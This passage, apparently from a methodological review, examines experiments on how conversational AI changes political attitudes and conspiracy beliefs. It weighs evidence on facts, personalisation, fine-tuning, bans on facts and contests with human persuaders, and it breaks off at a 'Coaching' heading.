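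The quiz and the policy contest differed in task, models, instructions and opponents, so the two results cannot show which difference mattered. They do limit how much conviction can explain. In the quiz, maximisers account for about 1.4 of Claude's 8 points if every assumption holds, and in the policy contest the AI won while using fewer maximisers than its opponents.

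## Experiments that randomise the model's instructions and training

Mediation models of transcripts compare people who happened to have different conversations. Researchers can avoid that comparison by assigning the AI's persuasion strategy at random. Talkative and receptive people then end up in every group in roughly equal shares, so their traits cannot explain why one strategy persuades more than another. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report the largest experiment of this kind in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, released as a preprint in July 2025 and published in *Science* that December. The paper is also the main source of the idea that AI persuades by packing conversations with facts.

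### The Science study

The team ran three studies of British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, recruiting through Prolific, an online panel. The studies included 42,357 different people, but the reported sample is 76,977 because it counts some of them more than once. Each participant answered three questions about a policy on a 0–100 scale, explained their view in writing, had a conversation of two to ten turns and answered the questions again. In the treatment group, the AI argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Most of the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, such as cats or dogs. The treatment conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

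A computer randomly assigned the model, the strategy and whether the AI had information about the participant. In the second and third studies, it also assigned extra training for persuasion. The 19 models ranged from an open model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, among the most capable models of spring 2025. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, at slightly different rates across conditions, but the key results held when the team replaced the missing responses with those participants' starting attitudes.

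The AI received one of eight instructions. The basic one asked it only to be as persuasive as it could.

| Strategy | What the AI was to do | Effect relative to the basic prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
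| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Tie the policy to the participant's own values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the participant's views before arguing | −1.53 |

Compared with the control group, the information prompt moved attitudes by 10.60 pp and the basic prompt by 8.34 pp. The information prompt's effect was 27% larger, and the 95% interval for the difference was 1.84 to 2.75 pp. When GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations, the strategy each prompt called for got the highest average score, so the models apparently followed their instructions, though no human checked the grades.

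The poor results for moral reframing and deep canvassing come from tests in which AI used these methods. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may respond differently to a human who listens, for instance if they find AI less empathic. Conversation length may also matter, because a persuader who uses the first few turns of a short conversation to ask questions has fewer left for arguments.

### Personalisation and training

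The team tested three kinds of personalisation: giving the AI the participant's starting attitude and written reasons, training it on conversations that included personal details, and using a reward model that chose among replies based on those details. On average, personalisation added 0.43 pp [0.22, 0.64] to an effect of 8.5 pp, and no version added more than 1 pp. The comparison does not measure the effect of adapting to what participants wrote during the chat, since an AI without the personal information could still do that.

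Training for persuasion took two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other method used a reward model to score at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. In two open Llama models, fine-tuning added 0.26 percentage points (pp), which could be due to chance, while the reward model added 2.32 pp to a baseline effect of 7.3 pp. The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from 5.9 to 9.0 pp, about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the reward model added only 0.63 pp on average.

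Developers' own training could matter more than either method. Two versions of GPT-4o that the team believed to be the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.50 pp. By comparison, a tenfold increase in training computing power was associated with a gain of 1.59 pp across all the models.

A smaller experiment got the opposite result for fine-tuning. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues. Some texts were neutral, and the others came from GPT-4 or one of three versions of a small Llama model. The first version was trained on conspiracy websites, the second was also fine-tuned on persuasive arguments, and the third was further trained on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. Fine-tuning on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard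 deviations over the conspiracy-trained model, and the last stage added only 0.03. The effects of training depended on people's initial attitudes.

The two results for fine-tuning are hard to compare. The Llama models in the Science study were already persuasive before fine-tuning, whereas a model trained on text from conspiracy websites may have had more room to improve. Dalmiere and colleagues also found no difference between GPT-4's texts and neutral ones, although a single message from GPT-4o moved attitudes by about 6 percentage points in the Science study. Their setting is therefore a poor guide to the size of effects elsewhere. Training can also change every feature of a text at once, which makes it hard to identify the mechanism.

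### Conversation against a single message

Two of the Science studies included people who read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. With GPT-4o, the message moved attitudes by 6.1 pp, and conversation moved them 2.94 pp more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved attitudes by 6.9 pp, and conversation moved them 3.60 pp more. (The paper gives the GPT-4o advantage as 41%, but its figures imply about 48%.) A conversation differs from a 200-word message in length, number of claims and interactivity, so this comparison does not show which of these caused the advantage.

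When the team contacted participants from the first study again a month later, the effect of the GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 percentage points, and the effect of the message from 6.1 to 3.0 percentage points. These later estimates are imprecise, but they provide little evidence that the conversation's advantage over the message lasted.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a single generic message with messages tailored to the reader and interactive exchanges with an AI. All three changed attitudes, but neither tailoring nor interaction added much to the generic message's initial effect.

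The two papers hardly disagree on tailoring, because a study of ordinary size would nearly always miss an effect of 0.43 pp. Attitudes in the Science study had a standard deviation of about 16 points after adjusting for people's initial attitudes. With that much variation, an experiment with two equal groups would need about 43,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the contrast between the findings on conversation as sharp and note that the earlier work was smaller. Sample size may explain part of the difference, although detecting a gap of 2.94 pp takes only about 460 people in each group. The AI's strategy during the conversation could explain more. In the third Science study, the best and worst strategies were 6.3 pp apart, more than the whole advantage of conversation over a message. An interactive AI with an unsuitable strategy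 could therefore be no more persuasive than a good written message.

### From conversations to a value per claim

To find out why some strategies worked better, the team had GPT-4o list the 466,769 fact-checkable claims in the messages. They then compared strategies rather than individual conversations.

First, the team calculated the average claim count and the average final attitude for each strategy in each of four sets of conversations, two from the first study and one from each of the others. This gave 32 pairs of averages.

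| Strategy, third study | Claims per conversation | Attitude relative to the basic prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.81 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.16 |
| Mixed | 12.4 | +1.87 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.91 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.80 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.47 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.82 |

They then fitted a line through the 32 points with a Bayesian meta-regression, which treats each average as an estimate with its own sampling error so that noise in the averages does not weaken the estimated relationship. They gave each set of conversations its own intercept so that differences between studies would not affect the slope. The slope was 0.30 percentage points per claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

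A companion model estimated the correlation between claims and attitudes across strategies at 0.76 [0.05, 0.99] in the preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) and 0.77 [0.09, 0.99] in the version accepted by *Science*. The other main figures in this section are the same in both versions. The interval is wide because there are only eight strategies, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no correlation to a nearly perfect one.

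Ordinary least squares on the published averages reproduces the slope of 0.30. Leaving out the information prompt raises it slightly, to 0.34, so the association does not depend on one unusually successful strategy. The slope is steeper in the first three sets of conversations (0.40) than in the third study (0.26), where the AI made many more claims, which might mean that additional claims have diminishing returns. Ordinary least squares gives nearly the same interval as the Bayesian model if it treats all 32 points as independent. But the same eight strategies recur in all four sets, so anything else that makes a strategy persuasive recurs too, and the interval is probably too narrow.

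The final step covered all the randomised conditions, including the choice of model, training and personalisation. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the average claim count in each condition. The team then regressed final attitudes on these predictions, controlling for starting attitudes and the study. They cross-fitted the forest, so each prediction came from data that excluded the conversation in question. Otherwise, the forest could have fitted the noise in that conversation and exaggerated the relationship between claim count and attitudes.

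To express the result as a share, they compared three regressions by their R², the proportion of variance that each explains:

share = (R² with predicted claims − R² without) / (R² with best prediction − R² without)

The "best prediction" comes from a second random forest that predicts attitude change directly from the condition. Suppose starting attitudes and study explain 70% of the variance in final attitudes. If adding predicted claims raises this to 70.44% and adding the best prediction raises it to 71%, the share is 0.44/1, or 44%. The team found a share of 44% across all conditions and 75% for models with commercial developers' training.

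This is a share of the differences between conditions that the experiment could explain. It is much narrower than a share of the variation in people's attitudes. It also differs from the proportion mediated because it excludes the part of the persuasive effect common to all conditions.

### Prompts as instruments

Randomly assigning strategies removes the bias that the trait U caused in the earlier worked example. Economists call a randomised influence on the mediator an instrument. With two prompts, the instrumental estimate is the difference in average attitude between them divided by the difference in the average number of claims. With several prompts, it is the slope of a line fitted to the group averages, which is essentially what the meta-regression estimates.

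Using the prompt as an instrument identifies the effect of claims only if the prompt changes attitudes through claims alone, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. Suppose a prompt adds 5 claims, each of which shifts attitudes by 0.2 pp, and also makes the AI's tone more persuasive, which shifts them by another 0.5 pp. The total shift is 5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.5 pp. Dividing by 5 gives 0.3 pp per claim, 50% more than the true effect.

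Could a strong correlation across several prompts rule this out? Add a second prompt that has twice as much of both ingredients:

| Prompt | Added claims | Gain through claims (pp) | Gain through tone (pp) | Total gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The three points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.30, so the correlation is 1, and the slope is still wrong. In general, if b is the true effect of a claim and d is what a prompt adds by other routes, then

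estimated slope = b + cov(d, claims) / var(claims)

with the covariance and variance taken across prompts. The estimate is correct if the side effects have no relation to the claim count, even when each prompt has some. This is more lenient than the full exclusion restriction, but with eight prompts a substantial covariance could easily arise by chance.

There are also reasons to expect bias. In the Science study, the information prompt asked for many facts, but also for clear explanation, material new to the listener, answers to common misconceptions, and logic over emotion. At the low end of the line, deep canvassing and moral reframing both began with questions about the participant's views, which reduced the number of claims and delayed the argument. These differences would make the line too steep. The norms prompt could flatten it, because it produced many claims about what other people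 think, and these may persuade less than claims about the policy. The analysis also omits message length, which had the largest single path in both sets of transcript models. The net direction of the bias is unknown.

### One claim, several values

The data from the Science study can be used to test the exclusion restriction, though the paper does not do this. If changes to the AI affected persuasion only through the number of claims it made, and each claim had the same effect, any randomised change should give about the same persuasion per added claim. The next table shows this ratio for several changes. The three comparisons between models come from the third study and exclude conversations with the information prompt.

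| Randomised change | Added claims | Added persuasion (pp) | Persuasion per claim (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in the open Llama models | 1.15 | 2.32 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | 6.46 | 3.31 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.5 in place of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 5.34 | 1.99 | 0.37 |
| Information prompt with GPT-4o of August 2024 | 7.93 | 1.84 | 0.23 |
| Grok-3 in place of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 10.10 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
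| Norms prompt in place of the basic prompt | 7.62 | −0.91 | −0.12 |

The values range from slightly negative to about 2 pp, a wider spread than sampling error can explain. The uncertainty is roughly ±0.5 pp in the first row and about ±0.1 pp in the Grok-3 row.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite the reward model as further support for the role of information, since it raised both the number of claims and persuasion. But at 0.30 pp each, the 1.15 extra claims would add only about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the actual gain. Unless the added claims were far more persuasive than usual, the remaining 2 pp must come from something else in the replies that the reward model selected. The same mismatch appears in the third study, where the reward model added 0.80 pp but only about 0.3 claims.

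Diminishing returns might explain the reward model's high value per claim, since the open models made few claims to begin with, but they cannot explain Grok-3's result. Grok-3 and the newer GPT-4o are both compared with an older GPT-4o that made about 3 claims per conversation. The newer GPT-4o made about 9 and gained 3.3 pp, while Grok-3 made 13 and gained almost nothing. Either the claims themselves differed, perhaps in relevance or accuracy, or Grok-3 had some other weakness that cancelled their benefit. Either way, the number of claims a model makes is not enough to predict how well it persuades.

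Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fit the comparisons between models better than claim counts did. After the conversation, people rated how far they agreed that they had learned a lot. Compared with the older GPT-4o, ratings were 5.2 points higher for the newer version, 1.8 for GPT-4.5 and 0.4 for Grok-3, the same order as their persuasive advantages. Across strategies, perceived learning had a correlation of 0.90 [0.55, 1.00] with attitudes, which was stronger and much more precisely estimated than the correlation for claims. The team used the rating to check that their results did not depend on how GPT-4o counts claims.

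Facts may persuade when the listener registers them as new and useful. But people rated their learning after the conversation, and someone who has just changed her mind may conclude that she must have learned something. Perceived learning also doesn't match attitude change perfectly. With the older GPT-4o, the information prompt raised perceived learning by 6.9 points but attitudes by only 1.8 pp.

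### Averages and individual conversations

The correlation of 0.77 is across strategy averages, so it does not mean that individuals who hear more claims are much more likely to change their minds. In the third study, the averages of the eight strategies have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with about 16 points for attitudes among people who received the same strategy. Differences between strategies therefore account for only about 1.4% of the variance in final attitudes, after adjustment for starting attitudes. The correlation looks so strong because averaging over more than 2,000 people per strategy removes nearly all the individual variation.

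The relationship between the number of claims and attitudes within a strategy can even have the opposite sign to the relationship across strategies. For example, one prompt might produce an average of 5 claims and a final attitude of 60, and another 15 claims and an attitude of 63. Across prompts, each additional claim then goes with a gain of 0.3 pp. But if sceptics raise more objections and the AI answers each with further facts, the people who hear the most claims under the same prompt will be the hardest to persuade. Within that prompt, each additional claim might go with a loss of 0.2 pp.

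The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. The figure across prompts estimates the average effect on participants of an instruction that leads the AI to use more facts, including the effects of anything else the instruction changes. The figure within prompts combines any effect of the facts with the effects of whatever leads some people to hear more of them. Neither figure shows whether one more claim would have made a particular conversation more persuasive.

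### Features that vary together

The problem with prompts is part of a broader one that political methodologists call text as treatment. Researchers can assign whole texts at random, but they usually want to know the effect of one feature of the text. Fong and Grimmer (2023) showed in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that random assignment is not enough to isolate that effect. Analysts must also assume that the text's unmeasured features either do not influence the outcome or do not vary with the feature under study.

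They recommend measuring and adjusting for likely confounding features, and using many versions of a text so that features vary more independently. The Science study has many conversations but only eight strategies. A regression on eight averages has too few data points to adjust for more than one or two confounding features, such as length and tone. The models and training methods provide more conditions, but they also change more features at once.

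In *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura proposed a way to adjust for text features that researchers haven't identified. If a language model writes the texts, researchers can record its internal representation, the numbers it uses to produce the words. In principle, this representation contains everything about the text that could affect a reader. An algorithm can then learn from the representation which other features to hold constant when estimating the effect of the feature being studied.

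The method still needs texts in which the feature of interest varies while the rest stays the same. This may be impossible for the number of claims and length, since a thirty-word message can't contain twenty claims. In a conversation, the participant's objections also influence the AI's next message, so adjusting for the AI's words may mean adjusting for the participant's reactions as well. If researchers can still choose the AI's instructions, it is simpler to vary claims, length and tone separately at random.

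### Persuasion with few claims

Even if the estimate of 0.30 pp per claim is correct, claims account for only a small part of the total effect. The average conversation in the Science study contained 5.6 claims and moved attitudes by 9.4 pp, so claims would contribute 1.7 pp, or 18%. They would explain most of the difference between the average conversation and the most persuasive ones. In the 500 conversations that a random forest predicted would be most persuasive, the AI made 22.5 claims on average and moved attitudes by 15.9 pp. The 17 additional claims would account for about 5 of the additional 6.5 pp.

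The 18% could be too low if the first few claims in a conversation matter more than later ones, because a straight line would then understate the contribution of claims. But in the second set from the first study, GPT-4o averaged only 0.9 claims per conversation when it used deep canvassing, and attitudes still ended up between 7 and 8 points higher than in the control group, compared with about 9 points for all strategies together. An argument about fairness or a question that makes someone reconsider can persuade without containing anything to check. However, these conversations had few facts because the AI spent its turns on something else, and the team did not instruct it to make its usual case without facts in any of the eight conditions.

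## Experiments that remove facts or other ingredients

In a removal experiment, all participants talk to an AI with the same goal, but in a randomly chosen share of the conversations, researchers forbid the AI from using one ingredient, such as facts. The effect that remains when the AI can't use any facts is an estimate of the controlled direct effect at zero, which is the effect of a persuasive conversation when participants hear no factual claims. Researchers have tested AI persuasion without facts in conversations about conspiracy theories and elections, but not policy.

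A clear loss of persuasion shows that the ingredient matters in that setting. It does not show how much of the original effect passed through the ingredient, because an AI that may not cite evidence has to fill its turns with something else. Suppose a conversation moves attitudes by 10 points, 6 through facts and 4 through everything else. A ban on facts could then produce very different results:

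| What the ban does | Effect left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the facts and changes nothing else | 4 | 6 |
| Removes only half of the facts | 7 | 3 |
| Removes the facts, and the AI tells stories worth 2 points instead | 6 | 4 |
| Removes the facts and makes the rest vague or awkward, which costs 3 more points | 1 | 9 |

Several of these things can happen at once and cancel out, so even a loss of exactly 6 would not prove that the ban removed the facts and changed nothing else. Even if researchers count the facts and find none left, they must still judge whether the new text is otherwise a fair version of the old one.

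The effect of one ingredient can also depend on another. If facts persuade only when an argument connects them to the issue, removing either the facts or the argument eliminates the entire 10-point effect, so the two losses add up to 20 points. If facts and rapport can replace each other, removing either one reduces persuasion only a little, and a researcher who tests them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

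### Conspiracy beliefs without counterevidence

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, using evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This was surprising because influential theories hold that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist counterevidence. The study did not establish whether the evidence or something else about the conversation caused the reduction.

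The team's follow-up, *Just the facts*, assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. In one version, the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and in another they asked participants to debate it. Other versions changed the AI's behaviour, for example by making it concise or having it offer factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The conversation reduced belief in every version except the one in which the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

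The AI still reduced belief when it gave facts without trying to persuade, but not when it tried to persuade without counterevidence. If the effect came mainly from persuasive technique or from the attention of a patient listener, the results should have been reversed.

With eight versions, however, each had only about 160 people, so the finding of "no effect" is imprecise. If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The usual 20% reduction would take someone who starts at 80 down to 64, a fall of 16 points. On these assumptions, the version without counterevidence could have kept up to a quarter of the usual effect without anyone detecting it.

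The instruction sharply reduced GPT-4's use of facts and evidence, and the model used more stories and metaphors instead. The experiment therefore compared evidence with storytelling, and the result could partly reflect how poorly metaphors work as a reply to someone who has just explained why she thinks an event was staged.

Costello and colleagues also fitted a mediation model, in which reasoning-based tactics were the only significant mediator of belief change. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly said that the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach had convinced them. Both findings agree with the removal result, but they are weaker evidence because the mediation model assumes sequential ignorability, and people who have changed their minds may prefer to credit the evidence even if something else persuaded them.

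Facts may also need to be delivered in conversation to persuade people. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Those who discussed their suspicions with an AI for five turns ended with conspiracy belief 0.38 standard deviations lower than a comparison group. Some of the comparison group had talked to an AI about something irrelevant, and others had read a fact sheet about the shooting. The estimate combines the two, so it does not show how much the conversation outperformed the fact sheet. But *Just the facts* identifies the main strength of the AI's counterarguments as responding to a person's particular reasons for a belief, and a fact sheet cannot do that.

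### Two elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied three national elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people had a three-round conversation with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Afterward, the two groups' preferences differed by 2.9 points [2.0, 3.7].

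The experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced larger effects, and some of their conditions removed part of the AI's usual approach. In Canada, 1,530 people talked to an AI that supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre and argued either in its usual way or without facts. In Poland, 2,118 people talked to an AI that supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The Polish experiment had two further conditions. In one, the AI had to make a case that would appeal to voters in general, without personalising its arguments. In the other, it received no advice on how to persuade.

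None of these experiments had a neutral control group, so the effect in the next table is the difference between the average preferences of people who talked to the two opposing AIs. This difference is larger than the effect of either AI alone. The intervals for the altered conditions are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Condition | Distance between the two audiences (points) | Change from the usual AI (points) |
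|---|---|---|
| Canada, usual | 10.0 [7.5, 12.6] | |
| Canada, no facts | 4.2 [1.9, 6.5] | −5.9 [−9.3, −2.5] |
| Poland, usual | 9.9 [6.7, 13.2] | |
| Poland, no facts | 2.2 [−0.2, 4.6] | −7.7 [−11.8, −3.7] |
| Poland, no personalisation | 8.4 [5.3, 11.4] | −1.6 [−6.0, 2.9] |
| Poland, no advice on persuasion | 8.1 [5.0, 11.2] | −1.8 [−6.3, 2.7] |

The ban on facts made the AIs on both sides less persuasive, so one poorly performing AI cannot explain the result. In Canada, their effect fell by 2.8 points for the pro-Carney AI and 3.1 for the pro-Poilievre AI. In Poland, it fell by 3.5 points for the pro-Trzaskowski AI and 4.2 for the pro-Nawrocki AI.

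The ban's effect on voting intentions was less consistent. In Canada, the share intending to vote for Poilievre differed by 9.8 pp between the usual AIs' audiences, and the ban reduced this gap by 6.9 pp [2.8, 11.0]. It reduced the gap in Carney's share by 4.1 pp, with an interval that just includes zero. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions in first-round voting intentions. For a possible runoff, the ban reduced the effect on support for Nawrocki by 7.7 pp [1.0, 14.5], but this result is not significant after correction for multiple tests. A yes-or-no answer misses small changes that a 100-point scale picks up, so these experiments may have been too small to detect a reduced effect on votes.

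The losses also don't measure an indirect effect through the claim count. In each country, both of the usual AIs argued with facts, but for opposite sides. If they made about the same number of claims, that number can't have transmitted the difference between their audiences. The claims made the difference larger, so the claim count is a moderator in this comparison. The content of the claims, meaning which candidate they favoured, could transmit the effect.

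### The reviewers' doubts

The manuscript that Lin and colleagues first submitted to *Nature*, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, did not include the removal experiments. The published peer-review file shows how their explanation changed. The first version relied on a correlational analysis of 27 strategies in the American transcripts. Fifteen came from a review of political persuasion research and 16 from suggestions by OpenAI's o1 model, with four on both lists. The team left out "address objections" because an AI can rebut only the objections that participants raise, and people who raise many may be harder to persuade.

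In this analysis, the AI was more persuasive in conversations where it was polite, used evidence and responded to the participant's own concerns. An anonymous reviewer objected that this finding was only correlational and asked for an experiment that assigned strategies to the AI. Lin and colleagues added the Canadian and Polish studies in response.

The new evidence changed the paper's conclusion about personalisation. Responding to people's own concerns strongly predicted persuasion in the American data, but not in Canada or Poland, and removing it in Poland made no significant difference. Either personalisation mattered more in the American election or the original correlation was not causal. The Polish result shows that an AI can persuade well without personalising, but personalisation may still contribute, because the interval is wide enough to allow a loss of 6 of the 9.9 points. The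 result also extends the Science study, whose tests of personalisation still let the AI adapt to what people wrote during the chat.

In their signed review, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu objected that the researchers had instructed the AI to be positive, respectful and fact-based, so its politeness and use of facts were unsurprising. Lin and colleagues answered with the Polish condition that gave the AI no advice on persuasion. The AI there used nearly the same strategies as the usual one, apart from telling fewer stories, so the models relied on facts by default. Persuasion was also similar, with a Bayes factor of 24 in favour of no difference. This means that the data were 24 times more likely if the conditions were equally persuasive than under the alternative the team tested. However, the confidence interval still allows for a loss of up to 6.3 points.

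Another reviewer questioned the ban on facts, calling the instruction "extremely lobotomizing". The instruction barred specific facts, rational argument and critical thinking, but still told the AI to focus on the candidate's qualifications and policies. The reviewer wondered what an unspecific fact would be and asked to see some of the output.

Lin and colleagues replied that the ban had almost eliminated facts and evidence, but that the AI still produced meaningful arguments. In one example, the AI compares Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and to a skilled gardener. In another, it describes Poilievre as charting a new course through turbulent waters. The text is fluent, but the AI uses the same image for both candidates, and a voter would learn little about either from it.

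Their analysis of the transcripts confirms that the ban removed more than facts. The AI also did much less to answer likely counterarguments in advance or to prompt participants to think the issue through. It told more stories, built more rapport and tried harder to stimulate enthusiasm. The loss of persuasion therefore combines the effects of removing facts, reducing reasoning and using other tactics more. Some of those other tactics may have persuaded people, in which case removing facts and reasoning reduced persuasion by more than the table shows.

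The AI could have become less persuasive just because it had to follow an awkward restriction. The Polish experiment offers a partial check because it also tested a ban on personalisation. The distance between the audiences was 6.2 points [2.3, 10.0] smaller under the ban on facts than under the ban on personalisation, so a restriction alone does not explain the loss. However, avoiding personal references is easier than discussing an election without facts or reasons. A fairer comparison would forbid something equally central to the text while allowing evidence, or forbid facts while allowing reasoned argument.

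The conspiracy and election studies agree, but they are also less independent than they look. Costello, Pennycook and Rand are among Lin's co-authors, and the election team modelled its ban on the one in *Just the facts*. If such a ban damages the text in ways unrelated to facts, it would do so in both studies. Lin and colleagues call for work on more selective instructions and on statistical methods, such as instrumental variables, that could separate the effects of strategies that change together under one instruction.

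### Conspiracies, candidates and policies

For policy issues, the nearest comparison comes from the Science study, in which GPT-4o made hardly any factual claims when it used deep canvassing. The next table compares that result with the results of the bans.

| Setting | How the AI came to use few or no facts | Share of the usual effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs | Ban on counterevidence | None detected |
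| Canadian election | Ban on facts and reasoned argument | 41% [18%, 70%] |
| Polish election | Ban on facts and reasoned argument | 22% [−2%, 51%] |
| British policy issues | Choice of strategy, with no ban | Roughly 80 to 90% |

The topic of conversation may explain part of this pattern. Whether a shooting was staged is a factual question, so an AI that cannot discuss the evidence has few other ways to persuade. Preferences between candidates depend partly on facts about their records and plans. People can also change their minds about a policy by reconsidering what is fair.

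But the instructions differed as well as the subjects. An AI that used deep canvassing could still reason and had a coherent plan for the conversation, whereas an AI under the bans had to give up reasoned argument along with facts. The figure for policy might therefore be high because reasoning persuades without facts, and the figures for elections might be low because the AI lost both. Giving the same ban to AIs that discuss conspiracies, candidates and policies would separate the effect of the subject from that of the instructions.

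The policy figure also uses the average effect of all strategies as its baseline, and many of those conversations contained few claims to begin with, so it does not show how much persuasive effect a highly factual policy conversation would lose without its facts. Lin and colleagues' fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, would have suited such a test. Among the 193 voters without an extreme view, the gap between those who talked to the AI arguing for legalisation and those who talked to the AI arguing against it was 22.7 points [17.0, 28.5], more than twice the gap in Canada or Poland. The experiment had no condition with facts removed, so it does not show whether facts produced this unusually large effect.

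Responding to a person's own reasons may also matter less for changing policy views than for changing conspiracy beliefs, since Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages were little more persuasive than a generic one.

### Who people think they are talking to

Facts might persuade because an AI presents them. One of Lin's reviewers raised the possibility that people regard a computer as more objective than a person. Researchers can test this by changing whom participants are told they are talking to, while the same AI writes the messages.

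In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and Alonso (2025) had an AI argue against a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief that the participant held. They randomly described it as an AI tool or a human expert, and separately varied whether it wrote in a human-like conversational tone. The conversations reduced belief in every condition, with no significant differences between conditions.

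A label can have an effect only if participants believe it. If half of the people in the expert condition had doubted that their partner was human, the difference between the conditions would be only about half of any effect of believing the label. A null result is therefore weaker evidence than you would expect from the sample size, unless nearly everyone believed the label.

Another experiment did find a difference, in favour of the human label. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* reports that a chatbot lowered belief by 13.8 points more than a control condition when participants thought it was human, and by 7.9 points more when they knew it was an AI. The AI label therefore shrank the effect by 5.9 points [2.6, 9.2], or more than 40%.

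In one experiment, the AI label made no detectable difference, and in the other, on health, it made the chatbot less persuasive. Neither result supports the idea that people are persuaded because they defer to machines. The health experiment shows that an AI given identical instructions can have quite different effects depending on whom people believe they are talking to. People may particularly want a human's judgement on health, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

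Equal results for an AI and a human expert could mean that credibility is irrelevant, or that people found both credible. To tell which, researchers need to make the source less credible. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics over three rounds. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

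By contrast, telling participants in *Just the facts* that the AI aimed to change their minds did not remove its effect. People may accept that a partner wants to persuade them as long as they don't think it is partisan. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, although it was arguing for one candidate. In Canada, the AI was also more persuasive with people who trusted AI in general. The bans on facts therefore measure how much facts add to persuasion when people have some reason to trust the source. The same facts could add less if they came from an AI that voters considered partisan.

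## Experiments that limit the AI's speed and message length

The bans on facts also restricted how the AI could reason, but a limit on its speed and message length leaves it free to use any evidence or argument that fits within the limit. When Hackenburg and colleagues imposed such a limit in their contest over British policy proposals, the AI lost its entire lead over the best human persuaders. They attribute that lead to throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time, and to the extra factual claims that come with it. The experiment is better evidence for the role of throughput than for the role of the extra claims.

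### The human opponents

Studies 1 to 3 of the contest covered 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. Each listener rated a proposal, such as abolishing the two-child limit on benefits or returning the Parthenon Marbles, on a 0–100 scale. A computer then assigned the listener to an AI, a human persuader or a non-political control chat, and the listener rated the proposal again after the conversation. Conversations had two to ten turns, each a listener's message and a reply, and nobody told listeners whether their partner was human. All the AI models followed an information prompt.

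| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 [3.3, 6.1] | 8.2 [6.7, 9.7] |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 [5.4, 8.5] | 5.9 [4.3, 7.5] |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers | 7.2 [5.8, 8.7] | 5.6 [4.1, 7.1] |
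| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 [6.8, 9.7] | 4.6 [3.1, 6.1] |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 [7.7, 11.8] | 4.1 [2.5, 5.7] |

The humans are unlikely to have lost because they didn't try hard enough. In every class except the random laypeople, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned an average bonus of £8 to £10 per conversation, with more for those who were more persuasive relative to the AI. The debaters chose the ten proposals by vote, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research before Study 1.

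No individual matched the AI either. The highest of 318 individual estimates, for a coached debater, was 9.9 pp, which was 4.0 pp below the AI's. The estimation method pulls each person's estimate towards the average for their class, so it could hide an exceptionally persuasive person. Without this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16.

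### Coaching

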